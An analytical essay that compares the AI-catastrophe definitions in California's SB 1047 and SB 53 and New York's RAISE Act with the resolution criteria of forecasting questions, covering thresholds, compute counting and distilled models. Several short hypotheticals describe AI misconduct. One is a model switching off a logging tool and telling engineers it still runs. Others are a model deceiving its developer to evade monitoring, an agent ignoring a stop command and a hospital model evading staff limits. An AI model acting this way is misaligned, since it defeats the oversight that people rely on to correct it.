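# Why legal definitions of AI catastrophe fit forecasting questions poorly

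## What a legal definition and a resolution criterion are each for

Since 2024, lawmakers in California and New York have written several legal definitions of an AI catastrophe. The definitions appear in bills and statutes on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, under names such as "critical harm", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". They help determine which companies have duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, and what those duties cover. Forecasters also need to define catastrophe, because they can't score a prediction about an undefined event. They could borrow a legal definition, but legislatures write definitions to regulate companies, while forecasters need to find out whether a catastrophe happened. These purposes lead to different lists of events.

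### How a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability. Websites such as Metaculus collect and combine these answers. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people trade a contract that pays a fixed sum, say one dollar, if the answer is Yes, so the price serves as a rough probability.

A forecasting question is about a target event, the event that the people asking want to know about. "Will AI cause a catastrophe before 2030?" describes its target event only loosely. The question writer turns the target event into resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is Yes or No. These state what has to happen, by what date, and usually what evidence counts, such as an official finding or reports in several major newspapers. Forecasts stop at a closing date. A resolver (a member of the site's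 staff, the question's author or a panel) then compares the evidence with the criteria and declares the answer.

That declaration determines forecasters' scores. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the question resolves Yes and 0.64 if it resolves No. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they assign to the resolver declaring Yes. If the criteria are narrower than the target event, a good forecaster will notice and estimate the probability that the criteria will be met.

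A flawed resolution criterion can make a question resolve No when the target event happened, or Yes when it did not. Suppose that a small company's model, well below the size that California's law covers, helps a group release a pathogen that kills thousands. A question that copied the California definition word for word would resolve No. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased danger, even if nobody is hurt. A question about catastrophes that counted every such incident would resolve Yes even if no catastrophe had occurred.

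A little arithmetic shows what the errors do to a forecast. Let *p* be the probability of the target event. Let *c* be the coverage rate: the probability that a target event, if it happens, also meets the legal definition. Let *f* be the probability that the question resolves Yes when no target event has happened. Then

P(Yes) = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe (*p*) is 5%, the chance that the question resolves Yes if one occurs (*c*) is 60%, and the chance that it resolves Yes if none occurs (*f*) is 0. The right forecast is 3%, and a reader who takes that as the chance of a catastrophe will underestimate it by two fifths. If *f* is 2% instead, the right forecast rises to 4.9%, which is close to *p* only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the question then resolves Yes, the chance that a catastrophe has occurred is only 61% (3 divided by 4.9). For rare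 events, *f* needs particular care because it multiplies the large probability that no catastrophe occurs. Skilled forecasters cannot correct these errors, because their task is to forecast how the question will resolve.

### What a statutory definition does

A company reads a statutory definition to learn whether the law applies to it and what it must then do. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists an "applicability assessment" as the first step for companies, in which a company works out whether it has trained, or plans to train, a model above the size set by the law. A company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model falls outside the category, however much damage its product might do.

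SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows how much lawmakers value such advance notice. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model with broad training data) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained one or begun to, and a large frontier developer is one with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The department must consider how well a person can tell, before training begins, whether the law will apply, and how easily outsiders can check. The definitions to be reviewed do not include "catastrophic risk", and the required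 considerations do not include whether the law would cover every catastrophe.

A legal definition also limits the burden a law imposes. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature writes of alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A forecaster has no such reason to exclude small companies, because counting a disaster caused by a small developer's model places no burden on that developer.

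Finally, a legal definition is written for courts to apply. A court can compel documents and hear experts, whereas someone resolving a forecasting question mostly reads the news. California's legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, and a question writer who copies only the definition omits that instruction. Lawmakers can also amend a statute later to add what they left out, but a question resolves only once.

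### The four texts

Two California texts and two New York texts supply most of the wording that a question writer might borrow.

SB 1047 was the most demanding. Both houses of California's legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and could not have released the model if such a risk remained. It would also have needed the means to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and a yearly outside audit. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and courts could in some cases have held affiliated companies jointly liable. SB 1047 came closer to a liability law than anything California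 has enacted since. The term "critical harm" helped define what a company would have had to take care to prevent, and a failure that killed someone could have cost the company a share of what it had spent on training.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a transparency and reporting law with civil penalties. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had expanded the bill that July into a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies, drawing on the work of a group Newsom had convened (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw several states shift from liability toward transparency after the dispute over SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, more critically described SB 53 as a law that lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

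Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every few months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

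SB 53 penalizes only large frontier developers, and only for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework, not for causing a catastrophe. A company whose model contributed to hundreds of deaths would owe no penalty under these provisions if it had published its framework, followed it and reported on time, though other laws might well apply. A court could therefore enforce SB 53 for years without having to rule that a catastrophe had occurred.

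That suits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy to use.

New York started closer to SB 1047. The original text of its RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025, bill S6953-B), also defined "critical harm". It barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required the developer to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. It gave private citizens no right to sue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that her approval depended on amendments she had already agreed with the legislature. DWT quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

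Those amendments became S8828, the amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and puts California's definitions in its place. It too is a transparency and reporting law with civil penalties. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme and write rules.

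| Text | Main term | Maximum civil penalty | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Critical harm | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger: 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30%; damages in addition | Vetoed, never law |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident | $1 million per violation | In force |
| Original RAISE text | Critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million | Superseded; in force for eight days at most |
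| Amended RAISE Act | Same terms as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The original text took effect under its own terms on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws, lists it as in force from that day. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. One section of the amendment took effect immediately and moved the start of the whole act to 1 January 2027, when the new article replaces the old one.

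Judging by the dates, New York's definition of "critical harm" seems to have been law for about a week. The practical accounts don't mention this. Davis Polk and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), give only January 2027 as the starting date. A separate entry in the same tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, puts the amended act in a "grace period" from 19 March.

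A forecasting question from January 2026 that referred to "critical harm as defined in the RAISE Act", without quoting the definition, would have lost that definition within three months.

The definitions in California's SB 53 appear unchanged since enactment. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (November 2026) lists the law alongside two newer ones on AI auditors and mentions no amendment to its definitions. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, but these are not yet law. The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027.

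Congress could also override all the state definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a House draft in June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws.

### From a difference in purpose to a difference in events

The general argument against using such a text unaltered as resolution criteria has six steps.

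1. A statutory definition exists to attach duties and penalties to particular parties, who must be able to tell in advance that the law binds them.
2. Its drafters therefore restrict it. They keep to developers whom the state can identify and reach, and to risks that those developers can foresee and affect. They also add carve-outs, clauses that remove some cases the definition would otherwise include.
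3. The target event of a question about AI catastrophe is a happening in the world. Thousands of deaths are as much a catastrophe if the developer was small, foreign or unknown.
4. So for each restriction there can be a catastrophe that fails the legal definition on that point alone.
5. A resolver who applies the text as written will resolve No in those cases.
6. The coverage rate is therefore below 100%, and the forecast will understate the chance of a catastrophe unless errors in the other direction happen to make up the difference.

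The best evidence for the second and fourth steps is in the California legislature's findings in SB 53. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. It knew that the law left out possible catastrophes. That was a reasonable choice for a law meant to start with the largest companies, but a forecasting question with the same gap would resolve incorrectly if one of the omitted catastrophes happened.

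The third step does not hold for everyone. An insurer with a policy on one large AI company, or a legislator deciding whether to tighten the rules for such companies, may care about exactly the narrower set of disasters that the statute covers. The statutory limits may suit those users well.

The sixth step matters more, because the argument shows that the coverage rate is below 100% but not by how much. If nearly every plausible catastrophe would involve a model from one of the largest developers, used in a way the developer could have foreseen, the rate might be 95%, and the loss would be smaller than the ordinary disagreement among forecasters. If much of the danger comes from open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), small developers and foreign laboratories, the rate could be far lower. Estimating it requires examining each restriction,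 and the losses can't simply be added up because the restrictions overlap.

### The case for borrowing the words anyway

Question writers who start from scratch also make mistakes, such as leaving "caused by AI" undefined or not saying whether injuries count. A statute's wording is already public, and the question writer did not choose it to favour a particular answer. Forecasters who otherwise disagree can refer to the same text when they argue about what a question means.

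Lawmakers also settled on their wording under pressure from lobbying by companies that expected to bear the cost. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsor says that millions of dollars were spent against the RAISE Act. People with money at stake look harder for ambiguities than most volunteers on a forecasting site do. But the companies were arguing about what the law would cost them, and a narrower definition can reduce that cost. The amended RAISE Act has a lower casualty threshold than the original, so not every change narrowed the definition, but nobody in the negotiations was responsible for making it complete.

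The legal texts give figures for computing power, revenue, casualties and damage, and they define the terms used in their definitions. But other phrases, such as "foreseeable and material", leave a good deal to judgment. Hochul thought the original RAISE text was not specific enough for companies to comply with. Someone resolving a forecasting question would have had the same difficulty and fewer ways to settle it.

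The strongest argument for using legal definitions in forecasting questions is policy relevance, because officials can easily use a forecast written in the law's terms. California and New York now share their core definitions. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on both, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks.

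From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and New York's new office must do the same from 2028. The official counts will be anonymous and aggregated, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from public records law, so a resolver will often be unable to match a counted incident to an event in the news. But a question on whether California's first report will count at least one critical safety incident can use the statutory term unchanged, because the legal category is itself the event being forecast.

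## Risk, harm and incident

The coverage rate depends first on what kind of thing a law defines. In SB 1047 and the original RAISE text, a "critical harm" is an outcome, such as mass deaths. In SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a possibility that someone judges before anything has gone wrong, while a "critical safety incident" is an occurrence that need not hurt anybody. A question writer who treats these terms as interchangeable can ask about the wrong thing.

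### What each term means

SB 1047 listed several harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model. The copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or heavy damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a loosely supervised model. It also has an open-ended item for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The original RAISE text kept the items on weapons and crimes but had no open-ended item. Under both texts, people must have suffered the harm before the term applies. A resolver can therefore start from news reports, count the deaths and then check the remaining conditions.

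SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model "will materially contribute" to deaths, serious injuries or property damage above fixed thresholds. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading control. This definition suits a law about safety plans, because a company has to assess a risk before it releases a model. But a risk can exist without any harm, so the question "Will a catastrophic risk, as defined in SB 53, exist before 2030?" could resolve Yes tomorrow if a developer's published assessment showed such a risk.

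The nearest thing to an event in SB 53 is the critical safety incident. In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, it means any of four occurrences:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. Someone dies or suffers an injury because of a "loss of control" of a frontier model.
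4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The amended RAISE Act, in New York State Senate (2026), has the same four.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill from July 2026, a draft that any state legislature could take up. It would make frontier developers liable, regardless of fault, for "catastrophic harm", which is again an outcome. The numerical thresholds are as follows.

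| Text | People | Money | How the harm adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation from 2026 | No period given; a "series of cyberattacks" can count together |
| Original RAISE text | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | No period given |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Single incident |
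| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 or more deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 or more | More than $1 billion in property damage | Deaths and injuries: single event or any 12 months; property: any 12 months |

The model bill has a further route with no number, significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough to meet its threshold. The model bill counts them separately. Summaries of SB 53 often leave out the injuries. The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, mentions only deaths. So does the executive summary of LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although both documents quote the full wording later. A chemical release that killed three people and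 seriously injured 80 would meet the threshold in the statute but not the one in these summaries.

### Reading SB 53 as the definition of an event

Suppose a question asks whether harm will result from the materialization of a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, before 2030. Then someone with ordinary access to a frontier model gets expert help with a weapon of a kind that no developer, government or researcher had ever considered, and 400 people die. A resolver who follows the text would reason like this:

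1. The deaths count only if they came from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
2. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, so the resolver must look at what someone could have known before the attack.
3. Nobody could have foreseen this route to harm. The danger was real, but it was never a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense.
4. If there was no catastrophic risk, none materialized.
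5. Nobody stole or altered the weights, the model stayed under control and it did not deceive its developer, so the rest of the incident definition does not help.
6. The question resolves No.

The answer would be the same if 400,000 people had died, because the number of victims affects whether the harm meets the threshold but not whether the risk was foreseeable.

A court might well interpret foreseeability more broadly. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and they don't require anyone to have predicted the exact chain of events. California's legislature mentioned AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings for SB 53, so a developer could hardly argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable because the pathogen was new. After a disaster, people also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which would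 push a resolver toward Yes. The foreseeability requirement therefore probably excludes few disasters of a familiar kind but more of the surprising ones, which people who ask about AI catastrophe generally want to count.

The word "material" causes a different problem because SB 53 does not define it. A company might have foreseen a danger and estimated its probability at one in ten million. If the disaster then happens, the resolver has to decide whether so small a risk was material, and the fact that it happened doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong. SB 53 also does not specify whose foresight counts, or as of what date.

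Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, raised a similar objection on behalf of employees. Luskin argued that the law's definition would require a whistleblower to have more than a good-faith concern and show that a risk is foreseeable and material, and that companies tend to read such qualifications in ways that narrow a law. Most resolvers, without an employee's access to the company's internal discussions, would have to reconstruct what was foreseeable from published documents.

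It is also unclear how much harm has to follow. Suppose a model helps with a biological attack that could have killed thousands but kills three. On one reading, the risk never materialized, because it was a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. On another, it materialized when the attack took place, and any resulting harm counts. The wording fits both readings, so a forecaster would need to know in advance which one the resolver will use.

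### Incidents that are not catastrophes

A question writer could avoid some of these problems by asking whether any critical safety incident will occur, but that would include events far smaller than a catastrophe. Loss of control counts if it causes one death or one bodily injury, and here the injury doesn't have to be serious. If an AI agent running warehouse machinery ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's wrist, that would be a critical safety incident, provided it counted as a "loss of control", another term that SB 53 leaves undefined.

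LawAI points out that deception is the only item for which an increase in risk is enough. For example, a model might switch off a logging tool during ordinary work inside the company and tell engineers that the tool was still running. If this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it even though nobody had been harmed.

Including such incidents can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in some period is 5%, and the question is sure to resolve Yes if one happens. Suppose also that, without a catastrophe, there is a 30% chance of a lesser incident that meets the definition. The right forecast is then

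1 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 33.5%

and if the question resolves Yes, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is only about 15% (5 divided by 33.5). The 30% is invented, and nobody outside the companies and the state is well placed to replace it, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers and the public to a confidential reporting portal.

The earlier texts were broader still. SB 1047 had a separate term, "artificial intelligence safety incident", for events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights. The original RAISE text (New York State Senate) defined "safety incident" to include a known critical harm, as well as thefts, failures of control and similar events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. Under either text, a theft of weights could count as an incident before anyone used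 the weights to hurt people. SB 53 moved away from this. Among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

The SB 53 list can be too narrow as well as too broad. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the "OpenAI hack" and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. Under the four items above, a hack that injures nobody can qualify only if it involves deceiving the developer or causes harm through a catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules the same month amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A question writer who relied on the statutory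 term to track such incidents would have missed at least one.

### Two definitions in one law

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" twice, once in California's Business and Professions Code, with the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, and once in the Labor Code, with the protections for whistleblowers. The two sets of definitions are nearly identical.

| | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11 | Labor Code, section 1107 |
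|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models | Foundation models, whatever computing power went into training them |
| Result needed when someone steals or alters weights | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| Meaning of "property" | Tangible or intangible | Not defined |

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a foundation model trained with a tenth of the computing power required for a frontier model, then use it to empty a company's bank account. This is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, which sets no minimum loss for such incidents, but not under the Business and Professions Code, because the model is too small and because nobody was injured. The theft alone might be enough under the Labor Code if the weights are property, but it is unclear from the Labor Code chapter whether intangible property counts.

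The difference probably comes from the bill's late amendments. These removed foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill's scope, according to the committee analysis, but the whistleblower chapter still refers to foundation models throughout. The main chapter of SB 53 also retains a trace of the older scope. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, although such incidents mostly can't exist under the chapter's own definitions.

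A question that cites "a critical safety incident as defined in SB 53" is therefore ambiguous, and someone who looks up the definition could find either version. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the whistleblower version on its own page. LawAI and Luskin quote that version in their articles about whistleblowing, though Luskin's list omits deception. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) mixes the two versions, describing loss of control of a "foundation model" but deception by a "frontier model".

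A question writer can solve this by naming the section and quoting its text. The amended RAISE Act has only one set of definitions, for frontier models, so a question that cites it avoids the problem.

### Lost share value

Both chapters of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not count a loss in the value of equity as damage to or loss of property. Suppose a model acting on its own breaks into a payments company and steals $300 million, and the news lowers the value of the stock market by $20 billion. Only the $300 million counts, which is well below the threshold.

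Excluding falls in share value is sensible for a law about safety. A company's market value can fall by billions after a disappointing product launch, and investors' reaction to an accident is a poor measure of the physical damage. But a forecasting question about economic catastrophe might well be meant to count these losses. The original RAISE text did not have this exclusion, and its phrase "rights in money or property" was broad enough that a court might have counted shareholders' losses. SB 53 also leaves it unclear how to treat lost production. A week-long power failure could cost an economy billions while damaging little property.

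### Harm spread over many small events

The thresholds in SB 53 apply to harm "arising from a single incident", but the law doesn't define "incident". Most readers would call it a single incident if one release of a pathogen infected people for a year. LawAI raises a harder case, in which a model kills hundreds of people in different ways and at different times. A court might then find that the deaths didn't arise from a single incident, regardless of the total.

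In a hypothetical case, a frontier model manages medication orders in 300 hospitals and repeatedly gets around limits set by staff. This counts as evading its users' control, which is on SB 53's list of conduct. Over ten months, the model's behavior contributes to 150 deaths, with at most three in any one hospital, and investigators recognize the pattern only afterward.

If each hospital's deaths are a separate incident, the largest incident has three victims, far below the threshold. If the incident is the release of the faulty model, it includes all 150 deaths, three times the threshold. A resolver could defend either view. Each death might also qualify by itself as a critical safety incident because it followed from a loss of control, so California could receive 150 incident reports even if the disaster never counted as the materialization of a catastrophic risk.

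The Future of Life Institute model bill counts deaths from a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models "over any twelve (12) month period". The hospital deaths all fall within ten months and involve one developer, so they qualify without anyone having to decide where one incident ends and the next begins.

A fixed period can exclude harm that accumulates slowly. If the same 150 deaths had occurred at a steady rate over two years, any 12 months would have included about 75 of them, too few to meet the model bill's threshold for deaths. The threshold would also not have been met if two unrelated developers' models had each contributed to 75 deaths in a single year.

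## Covered developers and models

An attack that kills thousands of people easily passes the casualty thresholds but can still fall outside the legal definition because of the model's size or who developed it. Since December 2026, there has been good evidence that the computing power test leaves out some of the world's most capable models.

### Four filters

The definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act work as four filters, in this order:

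1. Foundation model. A system that can only design proteins would probably fail here, however dangerous the proteins.
2. Frontier model, which adds the test of 10^26 operations.
3. Frontier developer.
4. Large frontier developer, which adds the test of $500 million in revenue.

SB 53's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" use only the first three filters, so they apply regardless of a developer's revenue. A start-up with no revenue that has trained a frontier model must report its critical safety incidents to the state, just as the largest companies must, although it faces no penalty if it doesn't. The common description of SB 53 as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue is therefore a misleading simplification for question writers. The National Law Review separates the tiers correctly, with the heavier duties beginning at $500 million.

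A forecasting question about whether a disaster met the definition of a critical safety incident can ignore the developer's revenue, but a question about whether California will fine a company for hiding an incident must take it into account. Whether a company counts as a large frontier developer depends on its revenue in the preceding year, so one that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become one until January 2028.

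A disaster counts under the definitions only if it involves a frontier model, and not every model from a frontier developer is one. A company that trained one very large model and ten small ones is a frontier developer, but a disaster involving one of the small models does not count. A large model may also fall outside the definitions while it is still being trained. For example, a company might plan a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and lose control of the model after 6 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer because it has begun training and intends to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, though, the model is not yet a frontier model, because its training has not reached that threshold.

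### Counting operations

The count in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The total can therefore pass the threshold long after the first run has ended:

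7 × 10^25 (original run) + 2 × 10^25 (reinforcement learning) + 2 × 10^25 (later update) = 1.1 × 10^26

A model with this history becomes a frontier model only with the last update, so any attack it helped with the month before falls outside the definition.

The statute does not mention failed experiments, the use of one model to write training data for another, or the large amount of computing power used to run the finished product. A resolver who followed the wording closely would exclude all three, but the text lists only what the count "shall include", so a lawyer could argue for adding some of them. Computing power used to run a model is the easiest to exclude because it is not training. If it is excluded, a thousand copies working together on a cyberattack would have the same operation count as one copy. It is also unclear whose operations to add up for modified copies of open-weight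 models.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without regard to their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The same machines running for the same time could do 8 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit or 1.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit, and only the 8-bit run would produce a frontier model under the law.

### Frontier-advancing models below the threshold

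*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures on its progress. The company's chief science officer published it on 4 December 2026 in response to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. The most important disclosure for anyone writing forecasting questions is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

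The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that many of the models used far less. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. Computing power would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and other work, but the size of one run would no longer indicate what a model could do.

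*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figures include reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. That makes them roughly comparable with the statutory count. A literal reading of SB 53's definition of a frontier model excludes most of the year's Claude models.

Anthropic did not say which models these were. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training costs from public information, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that several versions of Opus, a smaller model, had used less. If Mythos and Fable did use more, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and the threshold still covers its strongest models. A catastrophe that only the strongest model could enable would then meet this part of the definition.

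Dangerous capabilities do not remain limited to the largest models. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that training methods new in 2026 cut the requirement to about a third. On those guesses, someone could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and any further improvement in training methods would put an equally capable model below it.

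This can be put more generally. Let *C* be the number of operations that some dangerous capability requires today, and let *g* be the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. The capability becomes available below the threshold after

*t* = log(*C* / 10^26) / log(*g*) years

With *g* = 3, a capability that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 in one year, and one that needs 10^27 today will fall to that level in a little over two. The threefold yearly gain is an assumption, and progress could easily be slower or faster. But many questions about AI catastrophe run to 2030 or later, which leaves time for several threefold reductions.

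In 2025 the more common expectation was that the law's scope would grow. The law firm Orrick wrote in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold. That may happen too, since some companies can train larger models while others match last year's models with less computing power. For a catastrophe question, covering more large models helps only if the disaster comes from one of them.

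The effect on a forecast can be perverse. Let *s* be the probability that the model involved in a catastrophe was above the threshold, and suppose an event that passes this test has an 80% chance of meeting the rest of the definition. The coverage rate is then 0.8 × *s*. Here are two sets of invented numbers, with no false Yes resolutions:

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 5% | 6% |
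| Chance that the model was above the threshold (*s*) | 90% | 50% |
| Coverage rate | 72% | 40% |
| Correct forecast | 3.6% | 2.4% |

A forecaster who learns that powerful models need less computing power might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, because more people could build them. In the table, that chance rises by a fifth, but the correct forecast for the question falls by a third. Someone who treated the forecast as a measure of danger would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

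### Cost tests and distilled models

Two earlier texts, SB 1047 and the original version of RAISE, covered a model only if its training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the price fell to half that, a run of 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer would have to use more than twice as much computing power before the law applied. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper computing does not reduce its coverage, although more efficient training still can.

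In the version that AGORA reproduces, SB 1047 also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the developer reasonably assessed the cost of the fine-tuning at more than $10 million. The original RAISE text instead had a clause on knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger model or its output so that it gains similar capabilities. Under New York State Senate bill S6953-B, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

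This clause addressed the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed, but it was seriously limited because a "critical harm" had to involve a *large developer's* frontier model. A large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. If that model helped kill 10,000 people, the start-up's release of it would not have made the deaths a critical harm. The clause mainly covered small models that large companies distilled from their own bigger ones.

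New York's March 2026 amendment dropped the clause on distilled models. Under the new text, a distilled model probably counts only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations, since the definition does not mention the larger model's training. That could matter for the 2026 Claude models, because Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might have come partly from distilling a larger model. If he is right, and the larger model met the original tests of size and cost, the old definition might have covered a model that the current one leaves out.

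| Text | Which models | Whose model the harm must involve |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; some costly fine-tuned versions | Anyone's, if the model is covered |
| Original RAISE text | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | A large developer's |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Foundation models over 10^26 operations; no cost test | A frontier developer's, for catastrophic risk |

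### Governments and universities

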